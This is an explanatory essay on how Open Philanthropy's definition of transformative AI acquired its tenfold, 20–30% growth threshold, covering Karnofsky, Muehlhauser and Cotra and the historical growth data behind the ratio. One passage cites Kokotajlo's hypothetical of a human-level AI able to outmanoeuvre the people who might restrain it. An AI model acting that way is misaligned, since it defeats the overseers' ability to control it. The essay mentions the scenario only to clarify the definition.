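# Where the tenfold and 30% growth thresholds for transformative AI came from

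## The 2016 definition of transformative AI and the measures of growth behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave the term this meaning in May 2016, and its researchers later used it in forecasts of when AI might change the world. The 2016 definition did not include a rate of economic growth, but five years later Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined for the same organisation whether growth of the world economy could exceed 30% a year before 2100. He reasoned that strong evidence for continued growth of about 3% a year would rule out transformative AI this century.

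Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, made the step between the two. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that her 2020 report defined the term more precisely, as AI capable of a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

### Why a grantmaker wanted the term

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

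Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and they used the new term mainly to judge importance. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the definition, suggested asking of any cause whether something in its field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes. The organisation had considered US policy changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he wanted a category for even larger events. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he mentioned developments that might not qualify as transformative, such as self-driving cars, better surveillance, and automation with major economic effects. All of these interested him, but he thought that most of the cause's importance came from the chance of something transformative.

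Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he regarded twenty years as urgent by the standards of philanthropy, which often takes a long time to produce results. If the chance had been negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but at a lower priority. Davidson likewise later said that a timeline helps the organisation set priorities among its causes. Such a probability is of little use, though, unless people can agree on what would count as transformative AI.

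### Karnofsky's definition

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI. The short one, which he called rough and conceptual, covers any AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these events because he believed both had changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently. He also thought that new technologies and ideas, the products of applied human intelligence, had largely driven both, which makes the revolutions natural precedents for a technology that might supply intelligence in another form.

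Since the short definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits one or more of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to win wide recognition as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
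- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human employees, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, for over 50% of total world wages, or for both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The description of AI scientists combines a capability with a later judgment about its effects. The systems need only be *able* to work without people (Karnofsky allowed that scientists and machines together might go faster). But the technology they develop must transform the world, and observers must recognize that it has, which could take decades.

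The description of jobs and wages is the only one with a figure, which is a share of the 2016 labour market. It concerns what AI could do at a competitive price, not whether firms have adopted it or how much more the world produces as a result. Karnofsky thought AI of this breadth would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also thought it would probably far surpass people in some domains and so meet one of the other descriptions too. He did not make either outcome a requirement of this description.

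Economic measures capture surveillance and weapons least well. A government that could watch everyone at all times might change the character of civilisation while output grew at its usual pace, and a definition based on growth alone would leave this case out. Karnofsky listed a dramatic leap in surveillance among his examples, with the caveat that whether it would count depended on how it played out.

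He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought anything that met the long one would quite likely meet the short one. He also meant the term to be looser than three related ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence, as the term was used at the time, meant a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformative AI could be much narrower than any of these. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked many ordinary human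 abilities.

Karnofsky's post gives no growth rate. He came closest when he remarked that each of the two revolutions had increased the pace of innovation and growth, which he used to argue that further transitions had become more likely. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years used the longer definition, which is based on capabilities. Part of his evidence came from a survey in which AI researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, a concept he considered mostly more restrictive than his own. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his later post summarising Cotra's report for lay readers, also describes transformative AI without a growth rate, as powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future".

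### Muehlhauser's six measures

By 2019 Open Philanthropy's staff had found that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the size of change intended, he charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and marked the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. None of these came with a change comparable to the one that followed the first industrial revolution. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history, so the industrial revolution became the measurable one of the two precedents in Karnofsky's definition.

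The chart came from a long essay that Muehlhauser had published in 2017, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* It grew out of an investigation for Open Philanthropy, but he released it as a personal project that did not represent the organisation's position. His method was to list the aspects of wellbeing that seemed most fundamental to him and then to look for estimates reaching back to about 1000 BCE. For happiness and for social wellbeing he found no usable series. Six measures remained:

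- Life expectancy at birth. Historians' estimates suggest a pre-industrial world average of between 25 and 30 years, so that it moved by perhaps 5 years in all that time. The highest average since industrialisation, up to the year 2000, is about 36 years above the highest before it.
- GDP per capita, the yearly output of an economy divided by its population. Estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong put the world average at roughly 90 to 200 dollars (in 1990 international dollars) from ancient times up to 1800, then at 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.
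- The share of people in extreme poverty, meaning on less than a dollar a day after adjustment for the cost of living. The estimates start in 1820. For earlier centuries Muehlhauser drew a gently sloping line, on the view that nearly everyone was extremely poor.
- Energy capture in kilocalories per person per day, which includes food, fuel and raw materials. The historian Ian Morris estimated it for the leading regions of East and West, and not for the world.
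- War-making capacity, another of Morris's series, which Muehlhauser used as a proxy for technology in general. Morris gave the West in the year 2000 a score of 250 and gave no military system before 1600 as much as 0.2.
- The share of people living in a democracy. It stood at 0.69% in 1800, the first year in the dataset, and Muehlhauser entered zero for every year before that.

All six lines bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Wars and plagues barely show on the same scale. Muehlhauser estimated that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people, but it left no lasting bend in any of the lines. For a modern comparison, he used a universal cure for cancer, which would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. That would be a huge benefit, but it is a small fraction of the 36 years gained worldwide since industrialisation.

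The size of the change is hard to dispute, but how sharply it happened is less certain. Some of the lines are flat before 1800 because Muehlhauser had no data and drew them flat, as he says openly. The six measures also overlap, since a society that captures more energy will tend to produce more and fight with better weapons, so their turning upward in the same century does not amount to six independent findings. The chart's scale matters too, because on a linear axis anything that grows by a constant percentage for long enough looks flat for most of its history and then nearly vertical. A blog reply, *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), granted that living conditions had improved enormously but questioned how abrupt the turn had been. DeLong's figures do contain a real acceleration, since average output per person at most roughly doubled over the millennia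 before 1800 and then rose more than thirtyfold in two hundred years.

Muehlhauser also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bends, an assumption he called "quite plausibly wrong". He offered the charts only as a qualitative and "loosely quantitative" picture of what he meant by transformative.

### What the comparison leaves open for a forecaster

Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 needs a way to tell in 2036 whether it has arrived, and the charts do not provide one. An economist in 1850 with DeLong's whole series up to that year would have seen output per person at 300 dollars, 50% above the top of the old range of 90 to 200 dollars. But that range already spanned more than a factor of two, so the rise up to 1850 was no bigger than earlier swings that had not led to lasting growth. By then Britain's industrial revolution, conventionally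 dated from 1760 to 1830, was over, but nearly all of the thirtyfold gain was still to come.

The economist could have noticed how fast the change was. Fifty years had produced a rise that would earlier have taken many centuries, and one can measure speed over a short period without knowing how large the rise will eventually be.

Muehlhauser gave no rule for combining the six measures either. They have no common unit, and he didn't say whether all of them must bend or only some, or by how much. AI might, for example, raise incomes enormously while the share of people living in democracies fell. He dated the bends to between 1800 and 1880, and noted that industrialisation took decades to spread between regions and to improve ordinary people's lives within them.

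Another difficulty is deciding which event to date. In a footnote to the 2019 note, Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI within the next few decades. It saw a decent chance that developments in those decades would more or less "lock in" such an impact, just as the outcome of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, long before most of the world felt it. The moment of locking in is presumably what matters to a funder who hopes to influence the result, though no statistic records it. Economic growth can be observed every year, but it shows when the effect occurred, which may be a generation after the cause. A single year of fast growth can also be a rebound from a slump, so even a numerical threshold needs to specify how long the growth must last.

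### Measures of growth

Gross world product (GWP), the broadest measure of the world's output, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines it equivalently as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. GWP can therefore double if the population doubles, if average income doubles, or through a mixture of the two. The goods can become more numerous or more valuable. Economists remove inflation before they calculate growth, so if every price rises by 30% but output stays the same, growth is zero.

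GDP per capita adjusts for population. If a country's GDP and population both grow by 1%, its GDP per capita stays the same.

Davidson explains that many economists split GWP growth into three parts. Frontier growth is the growth of GDP per capita in the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, which economists usually represent with the United States. These countries can only grow richer per person by finding new methods. Catch-up growth is the extra growth of poorer countries that adopt methods already in use elsewhere. It can be much faster, because copying a power station is easier than inventing one. Population growth makes up the rest.

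Different measures can give very different growth rates for the same world. Suppose there are only two countries, a rich one with 100 people who earn 50 each and a poor one with 300 people who earn 10 each. GWP is 5,000 plus 3,000, or 8,000. Over the next year, incomes rise by 2% in the rich country and 6% in the poor one, and the poor country's population grows by 1%. GWP rises to about 8,312, an increase of 3.9%. Of this, 2 percentage points would have occurred if every income had only kept pace with the frontier, about 1.5 points come from catch-up, and the remaining 0.4 comes from population growth. Growth is therefore 2% if measured by income per person at the frontier and 3.9% if measured by GWP. In the real world, Davidson puts frontier growth since 1900 at about 2% a year and GWP growth over the same period at about 3%.

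Growth compounds, so an economy of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 103 after one year and 106.09 after two. The extra 0.09 is growth on the first year's growth. The average annual growth rate between two dates is the nth root of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, minus one, where n is the number of years. DeLong's figures for world GDP per capita are 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Their ratio is 9.63, whose hundredth root is about 1.023, so world GDP per capita grew by an average of about 2.3% a year over the twentieth century.

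Doubling time expresses the same thing in years. If an economy grows at a rate *g* (written as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03), its size after *T* years is (1 + *g*)^*T* times what it was. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For 3% growth, ln 1.03 is about 0.0296, and 0.693 divided by 0.0296 is a little over 23 years.

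| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 122 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 134 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate to estimate doubling time is accurate at low rates but less so at high ones. It correctly gives 35 years for 2% growth, but its answer of 2.3 years for 30% is too short. For the same reason, a tenfold rise in the growth rate shortens the doubling time by slightly less than a factor of ten. The factor is about 8.9 when growth rises from 3% to 30%, and about 9.2 when it rises from 2% to 20%.

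An economy with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. If its growth rate rises, say from 1% a year to 2% and then to 3%, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and economists call the growth super-exponential. Davidson finds that GDP per capita at the frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, while GWP has grown super-exponentially over the last 10,000 years, though the figures for early periods are very uncertain.

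Turning "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a growth threshold takes two quantities, an acceleration factor and a baseline. The acceleration factor is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, so a rise from 0.5% a year to 1% is a factor of two. The baseline is the present growth rate, which a forecaster multiplies by that factor. A factor of ten gives a threshold of 20% a year with a 2% baseline, or 30% with a 3% baseline.

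## How Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison into a tenfold acceleration

Cotra added a growth rate to the definition of transformative AI in September 2020, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system. In the forum post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that her estimates were very much in flux, that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to share its key graphs on social media. Her definition still spread, and Daniel Kokotajlo took it to be the standard one in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he argued against using economic growth to time the arrival of AI.

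### The definition step by step

Cotra adapted her starting point from Karnofsky's short definition of 2016. Transformative AI is software, whether one program or several, whose effect on the course of the world is "at least as profound" as that of the industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution drops out of this wording. She then gives "profound" a unit:

1. Over the course of the industrial revolution, growth of gross world product rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850.
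2. The second rate is ten times the first.
3. By analogy, transformative AI is software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, on the assumption that people use it wherever it would be profitable.
4. The world economy now grows by about 2–3% a year, so transformative AI must be able to bring growth to 20–30% a year.
5. If someone develops it in a given year, the world economy would therefore more than double within the next four.

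Cotra called this a very extreme standard. Most economists, she noted, would consider even 6% a year implausible for this century.

The rates of 0.1% and 1% are historical estimates that better data could change. If growth before 1700 was 0.2%, the factor would fall from ten to five and the threshold to 10–15%. The threshold is a range only because the present growth rate is also an estimate, given as 2–3%.

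No data could settle the third step. Cotra chose to measure impact by growth, to measure the size of the industrial revolution by the ratio of two growth rates, and to apply the same ratio to a world economy that already grows two or three times as fast as it did after 1850. One past transition cannot show that the next one of equal importance would multiply growth by the same number, so a reader can reject the analogy without getting the history wrong.

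There is a reason to measure acceleration rather than total growth, though. One critic of the definition pointed out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, but roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By total growth, the computer age has already outdone the industrial revolution, and the critic suggested that its software might already have a claim to be transformative. The same figures imply that average growth was about three times as fast in the later period, well short of a tenfold acceleration.

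Cotra's fifth step is correct for the whole range but fits the bottom of it most closely. At 20% a year, the economy slightly more than doubles in four years, growing by a factor of 1.2⁴, or 2.07. At 30%, it grows by a factor of 2.86 in four years and doubles before the end of the third.

The four-year figure also depends on growth jumping almost at once. If growth were 3% in the first year and then 9%, 14% and 20%, the economy would be only 54% larger after four years. Cotra took the size of the acceleration from the industrial revolution, but not the time it took. Her "before" and "after" are 150 years apart, so the industrial revolution is not a precedent for such a sudden jump.

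In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra expressed the threshold as a doubling time. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half years. That requires growth of about 32% a year, slightly above the top of the range she gave in writing.

### Multiplying and adding

Growth after 1850 was ten times as fast as growth before 1700, or 0.9 percentage points higher. If Cotra had applied the difference instead of the ratio, she would have defined transformative AI as software that could raise growth from 2–3% to about 3–4%.

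| Rule for carrying over the change | Starting from 2% a year | Starting from 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by ten | 20%, doubling in 3.8 years | 30%, doubling in 2.6 years |
| Add 0.9 percentage points | 2.9%, doubling in 24.2 years | 3.9%, doubling in 18.1 years |

On the critic's figures, the world economy grew thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, an average of 4.3% a year. If the threshold were about 4%, a return to the pace of recent decades would count as a second industrial revolution.

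The argument for multiplying the growth rate is based on how growth compounds. An economy that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 690 years to double, and one that grows by 1% takes about 70, so the extra 0.9 points brought a doubling within a single lifetime. Adding the same 0.9 points to 3% growth shortens the doubling time from 23 years to 18, which many people might not notice. Multiplying 3% by ten shortens it to 2.6 years, which is roughly the same proportional change as the one from 0.1% to 1%.

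Multiplying the growth rate is the better way to interpret "comparable to the industrial revolution", but the standard becomes harder to meet the faster the world already grows. After a tenfold acceleration to 30%, the next comparable transition would need growth of 300% a year. The standard also excludes much that most people would find extraordinary. An economy growing by 10% a year would double about every seven years and far exceed the 6% that economists already doubt, but it would reach only half of Cotra's lower bound.

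### The condition on profitable use

Cotra defines transformative software by the growth it would cause if it were "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Software can therefore qualify while the world economy is still growing by 3% a year. Muehlhauser had allowed in 2019 that the effects of AI might be locked in long before anyone felt them, and Cotra's definition includes a similar allowance.

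Kokotajlo describes several ways AI could become capable of accelerating growth without the acceleration appearing in economic statistics. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI, as in a cold war, so that most of the world's advanced research was never for sale. Firms might need years to design products around a new system, test them and build the factories. Regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the barriers. In each case statisticians would record ordinary growth, but the software could still meet Cotra's definition if wide use would have been profitable and would have accelerated growth tenfold. Kokotajlo considers her definition much better than a prominent alternative that dates AI's arrival to the first year in which the world economy doubles.

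Cost still matters under this condition, although slow adoption does not. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people who might restrain it, but few employers could profitably replace workers with it. It would therefore not be transformative in Cotra's sense, however dangerous it was. Karnofsky's description of AI that could take over most jobs included a similar restriction on cost.

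What is profitable depends on circumstances that the condition doesn't specify. A company that would face a heavy fine for using an AI system cannot use it profitably, so a strict law might keep the software from qualifying, unless the forecaster ignores the law and asks what would be profitable without it. The condition also doesn't specify whether businesses have already restructured to use the software. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors before electricity paid off, and economists have argued that such restructuring can hold output back at first. Growth in the first four years therefore depends heavily on whether a forecaster assumes the restructuring has already happened.

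The condition makes growth statistics a weaker test for transformative AI. Growth of 25% a year would be strong evidence that it existed, but growth of 3% would not rule it out, because people might have the software and fail to use it. Davidson began from the argument that good evidence for continued growth of about 3% would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows from his paraphrase of Cotra's term, "AI which drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per year", which omits the condition. Under Cotra's full wording, the argument also needs the premise that people would use transformative AI wherever it was profitable, reasonably soon after developing it. Competition between firms and countries makes this premise plausible, but the hoarding case shows that it could be false.

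### When growth can be credited to software

Cotra's definition also requires software to *cause* the acceleration, and growth usually has many causes at once. The critic who compared the industrial revolution with the computer age asked when it would be justified to credit a tenfold acceleration to software if several other factors had mattered about as much. Suppose that growth rises tenfold while software keeps roughly its present share of the world economy. The new growth would have been impossible without the software, but also without energy or skilled workers, so it isn't clear whether the software would count as transformative. The same question applies to today's software, which was necessary for much of the growth of recent decades.

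Cotra came closest to an answer in her interview with Filan, although she was answering a different question, about what her report estimates. She described a transformative model as one that would make the economy double within a couple of years and keep accelerating "if you dropped it into the world today". This definition compares today's world with and without the software. Power stations, laws and trained workers are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference in growth, even if the faster growth depends on them. Software's share of the economy does not affect the comparison either.

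This test settles cases that would otherwise be hard to decide. If a tenfold acceleration would need both new software and a new source of cheap energy, the software fails the test today, but it might pass in a later world that already had the energy source. Fixing the date also helps with gradual progress. If AI improved in small steps for thirty years, each release might add little to the one before it, but the last could still have an enormous effect if it arrived in the world of 2021. However, nobody can perform the experiment. Economists would have to model the world without the software, and those with different models could disagree about whether it qualified.

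Another reply draws on the definition that Cotra adapted. In his longer version, Karnofsky wrote of a technology "widely credited with being the most significant driver" of a transition, which allows for other causes as long as the technology matters most. If Cotra's "causes" means the same thing, software doesn't have to cause the whole acceleration. The constant-share example remains difficult, though, because several drivers might be equally important there.

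Kokotajlo gives a more practical reason not to worry. He considers what else could accelerate the world economy in the next twenty years, and finds space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all unlikely to do it. Robots might, but he thinks that would be because of advances in AI, such as better vision and motor control. If he is right, an observer who saw growth of 20–30% would have few explanations other than AI. At 6%, it would be much harder to tell whether AI was the cause, because cheap energy or a burst of catch-up growth in poor countries could account for a large part of the rise.

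The critic considered attribution a relatively minor problem and objected more strongly that AI could change the world profoundly while growth stayed the same or even fell. An economy that grows by only 1% a year becomes about 4.4 times larger in 150 years, and in that time software could still come to fix the values by which the world is run. Cotra defends the growth definition as the one that "best captures what we ultimately care about as philanthropists", but the critic thought it missed many of the outcomes people fear most. Kokotajlo similarly notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world growth had not yet noticeably accelerated.

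Karnofsky replied to the critic that the concept was indeed vague and that he would not simply hand it to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. But he thought it pointed at something important that he had not seen described better. He also mentioned a footnote in Cotra's report that allows for AI to be transformative without GDP growing as she describes. The critic, unsatisfied, asked why a concept too vague for a checkable forecast was precise enough for statements such as "more than a 10% chance" within fifteen years. The tenfold figure partly answers this objection because it gives such statements definite content. The footnote makes the definition somewhat less precise again, in order to include slow but profound changes.

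Even if people used the software everywhere, measured growth might not reflect how much they benefited. Philip Trammell, who has written on how economists measure growth, argues that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring explosive growth in prosperity without explosive growth in GDP, or the reverse. He defines the growth of real consumption as the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the share of spending on it. Suppose that AI doubles the output of goods that make up 5% of spending, while the output of everything else grows by 2%. Consumption then grows by 5 plus 1.9, or 6.9%. If these goods become so cheap that they make up only 1% of spending, doubling their output again leaves total growth at about 3%, the same as today. The profitable-use condition does not prevent this, because the software is already in full use.

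### The role of the threshold in Cotra's forecast

Cotra told Filan that the definition was deliberately neutral about what the software would look like. She and her colleagues wanted to name the effect they cared about without arguing over whether AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. Filan suggested that this might make the definition too abstract to work with, and Cotra agreed that it wasn't concrete. For the forecast, she therefore used a proxy, a single trained model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it.

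Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a model with roughly the abilities of a "virtual human", rather than calculating how much computing power would raise world growth tenfold. A virtual human is software that could do the range of things a human worker could do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She and her colleagues believed that training such software today would be enough to cause the acceleration, and that training something far less capable would not. Her estimates of the computation needed, based mostly on comparison with the human brain, span about 22 orders of magnitude.

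The choice between 20% and 30% has little effect compared with an uncertainty of this size. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, includes the same judgement in a footnote: the comparisons with biology largely determine the forecast, and Cotra would probably have used the same ones with a somewhat different definition. If so, her median date of about 2050 would have been much the same if she had asked for a fivefold acceleration.

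The definition matters more to readers of the forecast. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post critical of the organisation, treats Cotra's median as a date for artificial general intelligence. One reader objected that she had forecast something much more demanding, software that could bring about growth of 20–30% a year. Cotra had told Filan that transformative AI was a slightly broader notion than artificial general intelligence, and that a transformative model might be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Her standard thus requires extreme growth but only fairly modest ability. Those requirements are consistent only if AI of about human ability, once widely used, would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Anyone who doubts that should expect transformative AI later than human-level AI, perhaps by decades.

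## How much growth accelerated in the industrial revolution

Cotra's factor of ten is the ratio of two growth rates, 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850. Both rates were estimated later, because governments did not routinely calculate national output until the twentieth century. Estimating growth in the centuries before 1700 requires reconstructing the size of the world economy both in 1700 and at an earlier date. The same records can yield a factor below two or above a hundred, depending on the years, the measure of output and the method used.

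### How economists reconstruct early output

Economists estimate early GWP by multiplying estimates of population and average income. David Roodman, then a colleague of Cotra and Davidson at Open Philanthropy, built such a series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He put the world economy in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people with $400 a year each. The $400 is Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and Maddison's estimates dominate the subject. Nobody has evidence of what people earned in 10,000 BCE, so this is an assumption that they had about as much as they needed to survive.

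Most people lived only a little above subsistence until about 1800, so income per head could not vary much and GWP growth was mostly population growth. This makes early GWP easier to estimate, but the estimates are only as good as the population figures. Many of these figures trace back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Michael Kremer took most of his widely used population series from the atlas, and Maddison drew heavily on it for every year before 1500. Two datasets that agree about the population of the Roman world may therefore share a source. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes McEvedy and Jones's defence of their figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky.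 Well, not often." They could use censuses from ancient China and Rome, but they had far less evidence for much of the world.

Roodman used the atlas for population up to 1400 and Maddison from 1500. He took income per head from Maddison for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onward, with the Maddison Project's revisions for Western Europe. For the years between, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As he acknowledges, this assumption fails for the Black Death, after which average income in Europe probably rose. In his series, world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. But his separate figures for France, which draw on a study of recorded wages and prices for those years, rise by a quarter over the same century.

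DeLong, whose figures Muehlhauser used for his chart of income, filled the gaps differently. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per head was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used this relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the period when people were escaping subsistence holds for the millennia when they lived at it. The two approaches disagree even about whether income rose or fell between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison's world income per head falls from $467 to $453 over that period, then rises to $566 in 1500. DeLong's rises from $404 to $494 over the same thousand years, and only slightly over the next five hundred.

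More recent compilations still include Maddison's work. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, combines the Maddison Project's 2023 database, Maddison's own 2010 figures and official statistics for recent decades.

HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling, includes margins of error for its population estimates: 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. It does not specify how likely the true figure is to lie within these margins.

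### Growth rates since the year 1

Average growth rates for the world can be calculated directly from Roodman's series. He uses France as his single-country example because it has been close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually long records.

| Period | World output | World population | World output per head | French output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
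| 1–1500 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% | 1.01% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.79% | 1.30% | 1.45% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.78% | 0.93% | 0.84% | 1.08% |
| 1950–2019 | 3.88% | 1.61% | 2.23% | 2.22% |

World output grew nearly three times as fast between 1700 and 1820 as in the two centuries before, but almost all of that growth came from population. Income per head hardly rose until after 1820, when it began to grow fast enough that someone might notice within a lifetime. World output therefore accelerated before living standards did, and the two accelerations may have had different causes. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably contributed to the first, since they allowed farmers in Europe and Asia to feed more people.

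The long averages also hide very uneven growth. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 0.25% a year from 1000 to 1200, shrank slightly over the next two centuries, and then grew by 0.37% a year in the fifteenth century, 0.25% in the sixteenth and 0.13% in the seventeenth. Some of this variation may be an artifact of the data. The series takes its population figure for the start of the fifteenth century from McEvedy and Jones and its figure for the end from Maddison, so a disagreement between the two sources would look like growth.

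### How the factor depends on the dates

Cotra's earlier rate of 0.1% a year closely matches this series, in which world output grew by an average of 0.096% a year from the year 1 to 1700. Her later rate of 1% fits less well. Growth averaged 0.84% a year between 1820 and 1870, which is close to 1%, but most of that period falls before 1850. From 1870 to 1913, growth averaged 2.1% a year, more than double the rate she used.

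The table below divides the later growth rates by the earlier ones.

| Measure and earlier period | Earlier rate | Factor to 1820–1870 | Factor to 1870–1913 | Factor to 1950–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, 1–1000 | 0.04% | 20 | 49 | 91 |
| World output, 1–1700 | 0.10% | 9 | 22 | 41 |
| World output, 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| World output, 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| World output, 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 1.6 | 4 | 7 |
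| World output per head, 1–1700 | 0.02% | 21 | 65 | 111 |
| French output per head, 1–1700 | 0.03% | 34 | 48 | 74 |

Growth from 1820 to 1870 was about ten times as fast as the average from the year 1 to 1700, and growth in the decades before the First World War was about ten times as fast as the average from 1500 to 1700. Pairing the same periods differently changes the factor, and with it the threshold for transformative AI. Growth in the decades before the First World War was 22 times as fast as the average from the year 1 to 1700. With present growth of 3% a year, that factor would give a threshold of 66% instead of 30%. Growth from 1820 to 1870 was about 5 times as fast as the average from 1500 to 1700, which would give a threshold of 15%.

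The choice of end date matters more than the choice of start date, because growth kept accelerating long after Britain's industrial revolution ended. Comparing 0.1% with today's 3% gives a factor of thirty, and multiplying 3% by thirty gives a threshold of about 90%. There is a reasonable case for this comparison, since Muehlhauser's charts run to 2000 and most of the gains in them came after 1900. Cotra's definition refers to the same revolution but ends it around 1850, before most of the world had industrialised. However, including the twentieth century also means including antibiotics, computers and the rapid growth of Asian economies after 1950, which few people would call part of the industrial revolution.

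Errors in the population figures also affect the factor. If there were 75% more people in the year 1 than in Roodman's series, with the same average income, growth from then until 1700 would average 0.063% a year, and the factor to 1820–1870 would be 13.5 instead of 9. If there were 75% fewer people, the factor would be just under 5. The long interval spreads such an error over many centuries. The data for 1500 to 1700 are better, but the interval is shorter, so an error of about 31% in the population of 1500, which is roughly what the HYDE margins allow, could put the factor anywhere between 2.3 and 17. Choosing a later starting date to avoid the worst guesses therefore improves precision less than one might expect.

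### Output per head, France and Britain

Growth of output per head gives much larger factors than growth of total output, mostly because the earlier rates are so small. Total output grew at 0.1% a year before 1700 because the population was growing. Output per head grew at only 0.02% a year, which is well within the error of the estimates. In this series, French income per head was $1,748 in both 1500 and 1700 (in 2011 prices), so growth was zero and no factor can be calculated. A ratio is a poor summary of a change that starts from almost nothing, because small revisions to the ancient figures can double or halve it without changing our understanding of what happened.

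The acceleration also appears at a different time in a national series than in a world series. Income per head in France grew by 1% a year between 1820 and 1870, more than twice the world average, because much of the world had barely begun to industrialise. By 1870–1913 French growth had reached two thirds of its rate since 1950. The world took longer to reach two thirds of its own rate since 1950, and part of its later acceleration came from poorer countries catching up. A world series therefore reflects both the arrival of new methods and their spread between countries.

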